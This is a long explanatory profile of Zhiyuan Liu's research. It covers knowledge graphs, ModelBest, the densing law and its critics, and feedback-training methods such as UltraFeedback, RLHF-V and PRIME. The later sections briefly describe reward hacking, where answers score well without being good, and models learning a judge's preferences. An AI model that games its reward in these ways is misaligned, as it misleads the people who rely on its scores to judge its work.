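# Zhiyuan Liu on capability density, learning from feedback, and the safety of large models

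## Who Zhiyuan Liu is and what their work builds on

Zhiyuan Liu (刘知远) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Liu is also co-founder and chief scientist of ModelBest (面壁智能), which builds language models small enough to run on phones, in cars and on robots. Liu and colleagues at both places proposed the "densing law", the claim that the model size needed for a given level of ability halves every few months. Liu has also worked on methods for training models from feedback, and often speaks in public about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) and its risks.

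### Some terms

A large language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Their count is the usual measure of a model's size: GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion. Most of what a model can do comes from pre-training, in which it runs through a vast body of text and predicts, at each point, the next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions an algorithm nudges the parameters so that the right continuation becomes a little more probable. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many such training runs. A common form is

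$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where L is the model's prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text; the other constants come from the fit. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who published an influential early version in 2020, found that doubling a model's size cut its error by about 5%, provided there was enough data. That is a small gain for a large bill, but it was a dependable one, and developers went on paying for it.

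After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying examples. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An automatic checker can score a sum or a computer program, but not a letter of condolence. For tasks like the letter, developers collect preference data, which records which of several answers a judge (a person or another AI) rated better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and use its scores in place of the judge's.

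### From knowledge graphs to large models

Liu earned a bachelor's degree in 2006 and a doctorate under Maosong Sun in 2011, both at Tsinghua, according to *Zhiyuan Liu (刘知远)* on labindex, a third-party directory of AI researchers. After a postdoc, Liu joined the computer science department in 2013 as an assistant researcher. Tsinghua University's staff page, *Zhiyuan Liu*, still lists that title, but the page seems not to have been updated since. Sun and Liu now lead the university's natural language processing group, THUNLP. The group's older interests included word segmentation (finding where words begin and end, since written Chinese has no spaces), keyword extraction, machine translation and poetry generation, according to Academia Europaea's *Maosong Sun*. Sun's researchers also put much of their software online for anyone to use, and Liu has continued to do so.

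Liu is very probably a full professor, though sources disagree. Two articles from August 2026, 智东西's *中国最大端侧模型独角兽，启动IPO* (2026) and 网易's *规模之外* (2026) (a long profile of ModelBest on the NetEase portal), give Liu's rank as "professor", and labindex dates the promotion to 2025. A biography on a Tsinghua University site, last updated in June 2023, has "associate professor". So does 李 (2026), in *200亿估值清华系独角兽加入AI上市潮 面壁智能启动IPO*, a stock-market newspaper's report from August 2026. The newspaper's exact wording, "tenured associate professor", also appears in an undated course form from Tsinghua's 致理书院, so the reporter may have worked from an old biography.

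Liu's first big subject was the knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Beijing, capital of, China). In 2013 Antoine Bordes and colleagues had proposed TransE, a way of turning such a database into geometry. TransE gives every entity and every relation a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adjusts the vectors until the first entity plus the relation lands close to the second:

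$$h + r \approx t$$

A program can then guess missing facts by arithmetic. But many relations link one entity to several others (a country has many cities), while the sum on the left gives only one point. Yankai Lin, a doctoral student of Sun and Liu, worked on this problem. TransR, which Lin, Liu, Sun and two others published in 2015, first projects the entities into a separate space for each relation, so two cities can coincide in a space where only their country matters and stay apart in the others. In 2018, THUNLP announced that Lin had won a Tsinghua prize for young researchers.

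The companion problem, relation extraction, is to fill the database from text. Given a sentence that mentions Beijing and China, a program has to decide which relation, if any, the sentence expresses. Researchers had been making training data for this automatically, by taking every sentence that mentioned both entities and labelling it with whatever relation the database held for the pair. Many of those labels were wrong, since a sentence about a trade fair in Beijing, China, doesn't state that Beijing is the capital. In 2016 Lin, Liu and colleagues trained a network to weight all the sentences about a pair by how well each one supports the relation, so that wrongly labelled sentences count for little.

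The next idea was to combine this curated knowledge with what a language model learns from raw text. Tsinghua's ERNIE (Baidu has a different model of the same name) feeds a language model the words in a sentence along with TransE vectors for its entities, such as people and places. Zhengyan Zhang, Xu Han and colleagues published it in 2019, though 李 dates it to 2018. During pre-training, the researchers hid some of the links between words and entities and had the model restore them. ERNIE beat BERT, Google's model and the standard at the time, on tasks that depend on facts about entities, and roughly matched it on general language tasks.

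GPT-3 arguably made this line of work less urgent, because it picked up a great many facts from text and sheer size, with no knowledge graph at all. The Tsinghua group changed course within months. In 2020 it trained CPM-1, a Chinese model of 2.6 billion parameters and, by 网易's account, the first large Chinese language model from a domestic team. Guoyang Zeng, a 22-year-old student of Liu's, led the engineering, and the group released the parameters, the code and the training method. In 2021 the same people took part in WuDao, a programme of very large models at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. (李 gives 2021 as the date of the first Chinese model, which seems to run CPM-1 and the WuDao release together.)

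Their contribution to WuDao included CPM-2, which had an 11-billion-parameter version and a sparse version with 198 billion. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for any given word, so it needs less computation than its size suggests. The paper's subtitle, *Large-scale Cost-effective Pre-trained Language Models*, already reflects the later theme of efficiency. Liu's publication list, *Zhiyuan Liu*, gives 19 authors for it, with Liu fourteenth, among the senior staff at the end. Liu's papers usually list a student or junior colleague first, and Liu's part appears to be mostly direction and supervision. Several of the 19 went on to lead other work. Chaojun Xiao is the first author of the densing law paper, Zeng became ModelBest's chief technology officer, and Yuan Yao is now the company's chief scientist for multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text.

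Ordinary fine-tuning changes every parameter of a large model, so a laboratory with 50 tasks must store 50 full copies. Liu's group worked on two ways to avoid this. Prompt learning rewords the task so that it looks like pre-training. To sort film reviews, for example, one appends "It was" to the review and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to "great" or "terrible" as the next word. Delta tuning freezes nearly all of the parameters and trains only a small remainder, the "delta". Ning Ding, Yujia Qin and colleagues compared several such methods on more than 100 language tasks in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. On average, the better methods performed slightly worse than full fine-tuning, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Ding later worked with Ganqu Cui, another THUNLP researcher, on UltraFeedback and PRIME, the group's best-known work on learning from feedback.

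MoEfication, a third way to lower costs, dates from 2021, before the founding of the company that now sells efficient models. Zhengyan Zhang, Liu and colleagues noticed that in an ordinary model, most of the units in certain large layers stay inactive for any given word. They split those layers into blocks and trained a small selector to choose which blocks to run. The converted model used 10 to 30% of the parameters in those layers and kept about 95% of its performance.

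In 2021 the team also set up OpenBMB, an open-source community for large models that THUNLP and ModelBest now run jointly. It distributes models, along with tools for compressing them and running them faster. Li describes the strategy as trading open source for an ecosystem, meaning the company gives its tools away in the hope that developers will build on them.

By 2023 part of the group had moved on to agents, models that take actions as well as write. For ToolLLM, Qin and colleagues collected more than 16,000 interfaces to real web services, had ChatGPT write and solve tasks that required them, and fine-tuned an open model on the results. The tuned model performed about as well as ChatGPT and could also use services that were not in its training data. ChatDev, by Chen Qian and colleagues, simulates a software firm. Copies of a language model take the roles of chief executive, programmer,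 reviewer and tester, and pass a program from one to the next in conversation until it runs.

### ModelBest and the turn to efficiency

ModelBest came out of THUNLP in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, with Liu as chief scientist and Zeng as chief technology officer. The question-and-answer site Zhihu led the first funding round in April 2023. Two months later Dahai Li, who had been Zhihu's chief technology officer, took over as chief executive of ModelBest.

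At first ModelBest followed other Chinese firms into what the press called the "war of a hundred models". In 2023 it was training CPM-Cricket, a general-purpose model of about 100 billion parameters. Its managers met to discuss strategy around the National Day holiday in early October. People who were there told 网易 that a researcher showed experimental curves in which a smaller model matched the ability of a larger one. The managers dropped the big model, on which they had already spent heavily, and moved the resources to efficiency and on-device models. The first result, in February 2024, was MiniCPM, with about 2 billion parameters.

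Cost was the other reason. Liu has said in interviews that nobody is going to train a single model on several million chips, because no one institution could afford it for long. ModelBest, a start-up, could afford far less and had little prospect of outspending Alibaba or Baidu on scale, but it could hope to be first with small models.

This is the company's own story, told from participants' memories, and the profile appeared six days after ModelBest took its first formal step towards a stock-market listing. The company bet on efficiency before its scientists had measured how fast efficiency was improving. Both the profile and the founders' letter to staff of August 2026, which 智东西's *李大海、刘知远等联创发全员信* (2026) printed in full, say the densing law set the company on its path. But the team only proposed the law in 2024, and the journal paper came out in November 2025. In the autumn of 2023 the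 managers had some curves from their own experiments, and they may well have seen the trend early, as the letter says.

ModelBest has raised several more rounds since Zhihu's, including three in 2025 and another in February 2026, according to 杨 (2026) in *面壁智能启动IPO*. The backers include Huawei's investment arm, China Telecom, a Beijing municipal AI fund and Zhipu, a rival model developer that also has roots at Tsinghua. In the first half of 2026, ModelBest raised more than 5 billion yuan at a valuation above 20 billion yuan, according to 网易's *杀进机器人赛道，面壁智能怎么打出差异化* (2026). Yu (2026), in *Edge AI becomes China's next battleground as ModelBest tops US$2.8 billion valuation*, gives the valuation in dollars.

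On August 11, 2026, ModelBest registered with the Beijing securities regulator for the supervised preparation that precedes a listing in mainland China. A person close to the company told 财新网's *端侧模型企业面壁智能启动IPO辅导 最新估值超200亿元* (2026) that it planned to list by the end of the year. It could become the first developer of large models to list under a Shanghai rule for firms that do not yet make a profit. A contributor to 钛媒体's *面壁智能200亿估值疑云* questioned the company's valuation that month, pointing out that it had never published a revenue or profit figure.

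Liu personally owns 6.79% of ModelBest and is its third-largest shareholder, ahead of Li, the chief executive, according to the list in 中国基金报's *知名AI独角兽面壁智能，启动IPO* (2026). At a valuation of 20 billion yuan, that holding is worth about 1.36 billion yuan (some US$190 million) on paper. If small models keep catching up with large ones at the pace the densing law describes, ModelBest's products gain value and so do Liu's shares. This financial interest is a good reason to check the measurements behind the law, though it doesn't make the law wrong.

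## Capability density and the densing law

A model's test score depends partly on its size and partly on how well its developers trained it. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to separate the two. They compare the model with reference models of several sizes, all trained by one recipe, and work out how large a reference model would have to be to get the same score. This is the model's effective parameter size. The model's capability density is this figure divided by its actual number of parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The reference models have a density of 1 by definition. Liu is one of the paper's ten authors and, with Xu Han and Maosong Sun, a corresponding author of the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

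### From a test score to a size

If S = f(N) is the score that a reference model with N parameters would get, then the density of a model M is

$$\rho(M) = \frac{\hat{N}(S_M)}{N_M} = \frac{f^{-1}(S_M)}{N_M}$$

Finding f is difficult. The reference models have to be small to be affordable, and small models do little better than guessing on hard tests, so researchers can't fit a curve directly from size to score. Xiao and colleagues instead relate size to loss, the model's prediction error, and then loss to score. Even a model that can't solve an equation assigns the right solution some probability, and that probability rises smoothly with size long before the score improves.

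They trained six reference models, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or a piece of one). They measured the loss only on the answers to test questions, and had GPT-4o write out the reasoning so that each answer included its steps. To the results they fitted the usual scaling law, without its constant term E:

$$L = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$$

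The next curve, from loss to score, needs models that can actually pass some of the tests. For this they used finished and half-trained MiniCPM-3 models, ModelBest's own, with an S-shaped function:

$$S = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-\gamma(L - l)}} + d$$

The curve is flat at the level of guessing when the loss is high, and flat again near the best possible score when the loss is low. The constant γ has to be negative because scores rise as loss falls. When fitted on models with under 4 billion parameters, the curve predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters well.

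Running both formulas backwards turns any model's score into a loss, and the loss into a size:

$$\hat{L} = l - \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left(\frac{c}{S_M - d} - 1\right), \qquad \hat{N} = \left(\frac{\hat{L} - bD_0^{-\beta}}{a}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

The loss depends on the amount of data as well as model size, so the authors fix D₀, the amount of data used for the comparison, at one trillion tokens.

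### The trend

The preprint covers 29 open models released since Meta's Llama-1 of February 2023. All are base models, meaning that they have had pre-training only. The scores come from five public tests: MMLU (knowledge), BBH (logic puzzles), MATH, and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. Llama-1 has a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma-2-9B and ModelBest's MiniCPM-3-4B reach about 3. Xiao and colleagues then fitted a line to the highest density at each date:

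$$\ln(\rho_{max}) = At + B$$

Density doubles whenever At grows by ln 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / A. With t in days, A was about 0.0073, which gives 95 days. The paper's headline figure of 3.3 months matches the rounded value of 0.007. For the November 2025 journal version, the team extended the analysis to 51 models and to April 2025, which gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

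Suppose that an ability takes 100 billion parameters today. If the number needed halves every 3.5 months, then in a year it will be

$$100 \times 2^{-12/3.5} \approx 9.3 \text{ billion}$$

The preprint's 95-day figure gives 7 billion, so the two versions differ little over a year. MiniCPM-1, released in February 2024 with 2.4 billion parameters, roughly matched Mistral-7B, which had come out four months earlier. MiniCPM-1 was 35% of Mistral-7B's size, close to the 40% that the 95-day trend predicts.

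### Costs, phones and compressed models

The computation needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its parameters, so Xiao and colleagues infer that the cost of any given ability also falls exponentially. They cite the price of a million tokens, which fell from 20 dollars for GPT-3.5 in December 2022 to 7.5 cents for Gemini-1.5-Flash, a better model, in August 2024, about 267 times less. The price halved roughly every 2.6 months, faster than density alone would give, and they attribute the difference to better software for running models. Prices are weak evidence about size, however, because OpenAI and Google haven't published the parameter counts of these two models, and prices also reflect competition and profit margins.

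For on-device models, the authors combine the densing law with progress in chips. They cite an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. About every 88 days, the two trends together would double the effective size of the largest model that a chip of a given price can run, with most of the growth coming from improvements in the models.

Developers can make a model small enough for a phone by shrinking a larger one, either through pruning, which deletes the least useful parts, or through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a big one. Xiao and colleagues found that most models made this way had a lower density than their originals, with Gemma-2-9B the only exception. Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, for example, are less dense than the Llama-3.1-8B they came from. They suspect that developers stop training the smaller models too soon.

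They also found that density grew faster after ChatGPT's release. On MMLU alone, its growth rate rose from 0.0048 to 0.0073 a day, cutting the doubling time from 144 days to 95. A developer has about three months before someone can match a new model at half the size, and little time to earn back the cost of training it. The authors conclude that developers should aim for density instead of the highest score.

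### How MiniCPM gets more from each parameter

Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better data. Meta trained Llama-1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion carefully cleaned ones. ModelBest's MiniCPM models also depend on careful preparation of the training run. No laboratory can afford to try every setting at full scale, so the MiniCPM team tested settings on much smaller models and used the best ones for the full-size models. Both this method and the density calculation work because the curve that fits small models' losses also predicts, within limits, the losses of larger ones.

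The learning rate, one of the settings, controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Under the older cosine schedule, the rate falls gradually over the whole run, so developers have to decide in advance how much text the model will see. MiniCPM uses a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and drops quickly at the end, where much of the improvement in loss appears. A team can prolong the constant stretch for as long as it has data. It can also copy the model at any point and run only the final drop on the copy to get a finished model. With one long run, a team can thus see how a model would turn out at 10, 20 or 60 tokens per parameter, which would take three separate runs under the cosine schedule. Xiao and colleagues also trained their reference models with the warmup-stable-decay schedule.

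Activation sparsity, the inactivity of units that MoEfication exploits, can make a model run faster. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied how to train models so that more units stay inactive. They found that ReLU, an older activation function whose output is exactly zero for any negative input, suits this better than SiLU, which is now the usual choice. Sparsity hardly depended on the model's size. They then trained a 2.4-billion-parameter model with 93.52% sparsity that ran 4.1 times as fast as its dense counterpart.

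Sparsity makes a model faster, but it doesn't raise capability density as the paper defines it, because the inactive parameters still count in the denominator. They also still take up memory on the phone.

### Liu's case for efficiency

Liu concludes from this work that progress toward AGI depends on efficiency and not on size alone. In an interview quoted by 网易, Liu asked why everyone had to compete on the same road when so much territory was still unknown. The argument is based partly on the cost of ever larger training runs and partly on the scaling law itself, whose constants describe the methods of a particular time. Xiao and colleagues write that better data, algorithms and architectures can increase the exponent α, so that each added parameter reduces the loss by more. They expect density to keep growing for a considerable time because investment is so heavy, and add that if AGI arrives,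 models may do this research themselves and speed it up further.

The definition of density supports only part of this. Rearranged, it reads

$$\hat{N} = \rho \times N$$

Effective size is density times actual size, so a laboratory with good methods and a lot of money can increase both density and size. Developers have kept building bigger models. Latent Space's *Death of Params* noted that by August 2026 Chinese developers had two models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters, Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3. But Xiao and colleagues observe that Llama-3.1-405B, one of the best open models of its time, was not among the densest, and they explain that developers can rarely afford to train such a large model fully. That is a good argument against adding parameters without the data and computation to match, but it doesn't show that a developer of small models will reach AGI sooner.

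### Problems with the measurement

The reference models are far smaller than the effective sizes estimated from them. A density of 3 gives Gemma-2-9B an effective size of about 27 billion parameters, more than 30 times the size of the largest reference model. The formula also assumes a trillion training tokens, but the largest reference model was trained on at most 50 billion. Converting loss into effective size also magnifies errors. If each doubling of size cuts the loss by about 5%, as in OpenAI's 2020 results, a 5% error in the estimated loss makes the effective size wrong by a factor of two.

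An error that doubles every effective size changes B but not the doubling time. An error in α, however, stretches or compresses the whole scale, which changes the doubling time. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that the growth rate depends on the reference models and the benchmarks.

The reference models, which have a density of 1 by definition, were trained on MiniCPM-3-4B's training corpus. The method assumes that fully trained models made by the same process have the same density, whatever their size, yet MiniCPM-3-4B's estimated density is about 3. A longer training run or a better architecture may explain the difference, or the extrapolation may be inaccurate.

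In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Benjamin and Lawrence examine the law in passing and consider the result suspect. They object to the "tiny in-house models" and mention uncontrolled confounders and statistical tricks, without going into detail. One clear weakness is that the fitted line follows the record density, which can never fall. A close fit (R² = 0.912) is therefore less impressive than it would be for all 29 models.

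The benchmarks are a bigger worry because all five are public, so their questions can leak into training data. Xiao and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models partly for this reason, but they concede that many developers now mix instruction data into pre-training and that some models are over-optimised for the tests. They took most scores from the developers' own reports. Contamination probably affects newer models more, since the tests have been online for longer. If so, it would make density appear to grow faster than it does. They planned to switch to newly written tests.

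The law also gives strange results over longer periods. Three years contain just over ten doublings of 3.5 months, so a model that needed 70 billion parameters in 2023 should need about 56 million in 2026. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) points out that models several times that size, such as SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-3-270M, score close to random on standard benchmarks. Those two models are not the newest, but it seems very likely that the trend either slows down or stops applying below some size.

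### Facts take up room

Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, then tested whether the law holds for knowledge. Better training may give a model a more compact way to do algebra, but a model can't work out the year a minor university opened from other facts, so it has to store it. Earlier research estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter, and a founding year takes about 9 bits.

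Li wrote 1,400 questions, from capital cities to the research fields of little-known computer scientists, and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. For 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} N + \beta_2 \times \text{months}$$

If density doubles every 3.5 months, then 3.5 months of progress should raise accuracy as much as doubling the parameters does. In these data a doubling adds about 4.5 percentage points, so accuracy at a fixed size should rise by about 1.29 points a month. It actually rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, which is indistinguishable from no progress.

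At a fixed model size, scores rose much faster on reasoning tests than on tests of factual recall. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Scores on MMLU, which mixes knowledge and reasoning, rose by about 0.6 points a month. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of plain facts, rose by 0.03 points a month, though Li had SimpleQA scores for only ten models.

Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis from the first version of Li's paper, in which the monthly change was −0.0010. They flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, and found that the code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. When they corrected both faults, Li's estimate of GPT-5.5's size fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The trend stayed flat in every check they tried, including using separate baselines for each developer and removing models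 that Li had used to sort the questions by difficulty.

Li calls the result a falsification of the densing law. Benjamin and Lawrence reply that the law was never meant to cover the recall of facts. Their reply is a little generous to the law, because Xiao and colleagues chose MMLU as their test of knowledge and stated the law for language models in general. But the finding does not contradict the trend in reasoning and programming. A future ModelBest phone model may therefore reason as well as a much larger model does today but know far fewer obscure facts, unless it can look them up.

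### Parameters and computation

Benjamin and Lawrence also ask why the law counts parameters and not computation. Perhaps developers simply spend more and more computation on training small models. The cost of a training run is approximately

$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations, so a model can shrink while its training gets more expensive. The largest Llama-1 had 65 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. Llama-3's 8-billion version saw 15 trillion, for about 7.2 × 10²³. It is one eighth of the size and took about 30% more computation to train. Since the density formula holds the reference models at one trillion tokens, all the benefit of that extra training shows up as higher density.

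Density still matters to someone who has to fit a model into a phone, because they care about the model's size and not what it cost to train. But an improvement in density isn't necessarily an algorithmic advance. To show an algorithmic advance, a developer would have to reach the same ability with less training computation, which the densing law doesn't measure.

Jie Tang, the founder of Zhipu, made a related argument in August 2026, describing the industry's race to a trillion parameters as a detour, according to 张 in *智谱创始人唐杰聊Scaling Law*. In his view, parameter count means little unless one also knows the amount of data, how the developer divides its computation, and the conditions under which people will run the model. Many recent models are also sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters at a time. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active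 at a time. Tang argues that total parameters determine how much a model can know, while active parameters and the depth of the computation determine how long a chain of reasoning it can sustain. Li's data support the claim about knowledge, since total parameters predicted factual knowledge better than active parameters did among sparse models.

Tang's main evidence is a comparison of GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2, which have the same base model and number of parameters. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 for another month, mostly with reinforcement learning on long tasks, and the score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 53 to 60. Tang was answering critics who had asked why Zhipu hadn't trained a new base model, and so had a reason to frame the comparison this way. Liu could cite the result as a gain in efficiency, since no parameters were added. The densing law doesn't cover it, because Xiao and colleagues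 measured only base models. They did so partly because human annotations vary in quality, but this excludes a kind of training that now accounts for large gains.

The number of parameters is also a poor measure of how much computation a model uses when it reasons at length before answering. A 4-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens uses roughly as much computation as a 40-billion-parameter model that writes 1,000. To account for this, Xiao and colleagues suggested in the preprint dividing the computation a reference model would need for an answer by the computation used by the model being evaluated.

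## Training models from human, AI and automatic feedback

The densing law covers only base models, but Liu's group has also worked on the training from feedback that follows pre-training. ModelBest's MiniCPM models go through such training too. The group's methods differ in whether people, another AI or an automatic checker judges the answers, and in how much of an answer each judgement covers. Between 2023 and 2025 the group moved from scoring whole answers, which gives little indication of which part to change, to giving a separate reward for every token.

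### GPT-4 as the judge

In 2023 the leading companies had large collections of preference data, but open-source developers had little, because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), on which Liu is a corresponding author, used GPT-4 as the rater instead. The team took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and, for each prompt, picked four models at random to answer it from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. This produced about 256,000 answers of very uneven quality. The team wanted that variety because four near-identical answers would offer little to compare.

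GPT-4 marked each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer admits uncertainty where it should) and helpfulness. It received all four answers to a prompt together, with a written standard for each mark, and had to give reasons for its marks. In a separate pass, it wrote a critique of each answer and gave an overall score. The dataset contains 340,025 comparison pairs and was the largest open collection of its kind at the time.

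The team then trained a reward model, UltraRM, on these data and some older human ratings. Averaged over four human-labelled datasets, UltraRM picked the answer people preferred in 71% of comparisons. A version trained on UltraFeedback alone did so in 66.8%. UltraLM-13B, an earlier chat model from the group, beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 76.5% of comparisons when it gave one answer, and in 91.5% when UltraRM chose the best of 16. Reinforcement learning with UltraRM's scores raised the model's average win rate on three chat benchmarks from 52.9% to 69.7%. Its average on standard knowledge and reasoning tests rose only from 63.3 to 64.3, so the training probably improved its answering style more than its knowledge.

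GPT-4 also judged those chat benchmarks, so a model could do well by learning GPT-4's preferences. To check this, Cui and colleagues had three students compare some of the same answers. The students gave the group's model an average win rate of 64.3%, against GPT-4's 67.3%, but they differed more from GPT-4 on some benchmarks. On one, the students' figure was 46.3% and GPT-4's was 61.0%; on another, the students' figure was higher. GPT-4 agreed with any one student about 60% of the time (chance is 33%, because ties were a third option), roughly as often as the students agreed with each other.

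By that measure, GPT-4 is as good as another human annotator. But a single judge's biases affect the whole dataset, whereas the biases of many annotators partly cancel out. According to the paper itself, AI judges can favour an answer for its position, length or style.

Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, later found that some answers with strongly negative critiques had an overall score of 10, the maximum. Training on the overall scores therefore taught a model to prefer some of the worst answers. Argilla switched to the average of the four separate marks.

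### Correcting the wrong words

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), with Liu again as a corresponding author, collected feedback that shows where a model's description of an image goes wrong. Such descriptions often mention things that aren't in the image. Ranking two long descriptions is hard when each has its own mistakes, so the annotators took one description and rewrote only the wrong segments. The dataset has about 1,400 descriptions, averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. About 41% of the corrections concern objects, and most of the others concern positions, numbers and attributes.

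For training, the team adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford had introduced earlier that year. DPO needs no separate reward model. It defines the reward of an answer y as

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

where π_θ(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen baseline model, usually a copy from before the training, and β is a constant that sets the scale. (The papers call the frozen copy the reference model, but it has nothing to do with the reference models of the densing law.) Training widens the gap in reward between the preferred answer and the other one.

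In ordinary DPO every token counts equally towards log π(y). RLHF-V gives the corrected tokens a weight γ greater than 1:

$$\log \pi(y) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{unchanged} \log p(y_i) + \gamma \sum_{corrected} \log p(y_i)\right]$$

Here p(y_i) is the probability of a token given everything before it. N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, and it keeps long answers from scoring higher just because they are long.

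The paper's headline result, a 34.8% fall in hallucination, counts only wrong or invented objects. When people checked 146 answers, the share with such an object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. More than half the answers (55.5%) still had an error of some kind, down from 74.7% before training and compared with 72.6% for LLaVA-RLHF, a rival model trained on 10,000 human preferences. The corrections don't explain all of the improvement, because Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on human-written answers about images and stopped cropping the training images at random. Cropping can remove an object that the caption mentions, which in effect trains the model to invent it.

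RLAIF-V, a follow-up from 2024, replaced the annotators with open models. It breaks a description into single claims and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question about the image for an open model to answer. It is much easier to answer these questions reliably than to judge which long description is better.

Controllable Preference Optimization, from the same year, deals with conflicting aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on a single overall preference builds one fixed compromise into the model. Yiju Guo, Cui and colleagues instead wrote the desired level of each aim into the prompt as a number and trained the model to match it, so whoever writes the prompt can set the trade-off.

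### A reward for each step

A simple program can judge a model's answers in mathematics and programming. The group's first large project of this kind was UltraInteract (2024), a collection of reasoning problems with trees of correct and incorrect attempts. Lifan Yuan, Cui and colleagues trained the Eurus models on it.

But checking the final answer gives only an outcome reward, which doesn't identify the faulty step when a long solution goes wrong at one step out of twenty. Process rewards, which score each step, would be more useful, but someone has to produce them. Math-Shepherd, an earlier automatic method, restarts the solution several times from every step and counts how many attempts reach the correct answer. With ten steps and eight attempts at each, that takes 80 extra solutions for one problem.

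Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that outcome labels are enough if the reward has the log-ratio form used in DPO. They train a model so that r(y) is high for correct solutions and low for incorrect ones. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$r(y) = \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

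Each term is the reward for one step. In an invented example with β = 0.1, a three-step solution has log-ratios of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5. The step rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05, which add up to 0.15 for the whole solution. The second step's reward is negative because the trained model assigns that step a lower probability than the baseline does.

Any total can be split into parts, so it remains to show that these parts mean something. Write q_t for the sum of the rewards up to step t. By definition, exp(r(y)/β) equals π_θ(y)/π_ref(y). Now average this quantity over all the ways in which the baseline model might finish the solution from step t:

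$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\right] = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_{\le t})} \sum_{endings} \pi_\theta(ending \mid y_{\le t}) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_{\le t})}$$

The baseline's probabilities for the endings cancel, and the trained model's add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\right]$$

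So q_t is a kind of average of the final rewards still reachable after step t, and the reward for that step, q_t − q_{t−1}, is how much the step changed this average. In the example, q_t is 0.2 after the first step, 0.1 after the second and 0.15 at the end. The average gives more weight to higher rewards. It approaches the plain mean when β is very large and the highest reachable reward when β is close to zero.

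This identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. Only training on outcomes connects r with correctness, and a model that misjudges whole solutions will also misjudge their steps.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. The trained models then picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions by three other models, judging each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Those three models averaged 39.1% on the test problems without selection and 50.4% when the DPO version chose the solutions. The team's own reimplementation of Math-Shepherd reached 47.8% and needed at least about 40 times as much computation for data and training. A version trained with a different objective, KTO, reached 45.7%, no better than the 45.8% of the plain Llama model from which all the versions started. The test is indirect, because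 a reward model can help to pick correct answers without giving its lowest score to the step that contains the mistake.

### PRIME

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as training goes on. The model in training increasingly produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and it may produce some that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. The usual remedy is to keep retraining the reward model on fresh answers, but with process rewards this would require constantly labelling new steps. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this labelling by using the log-ratio reward. Ganqu Cui, Lifan Yuan and Ning Ding led the paper, and Liu is one of its senior authors.

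Their method, PRIME, starts from three copies of one model: the one to be trained, the reward model and the frozen baseline. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The model in training writes several answers to each problem in a batch (four in the main experiments).
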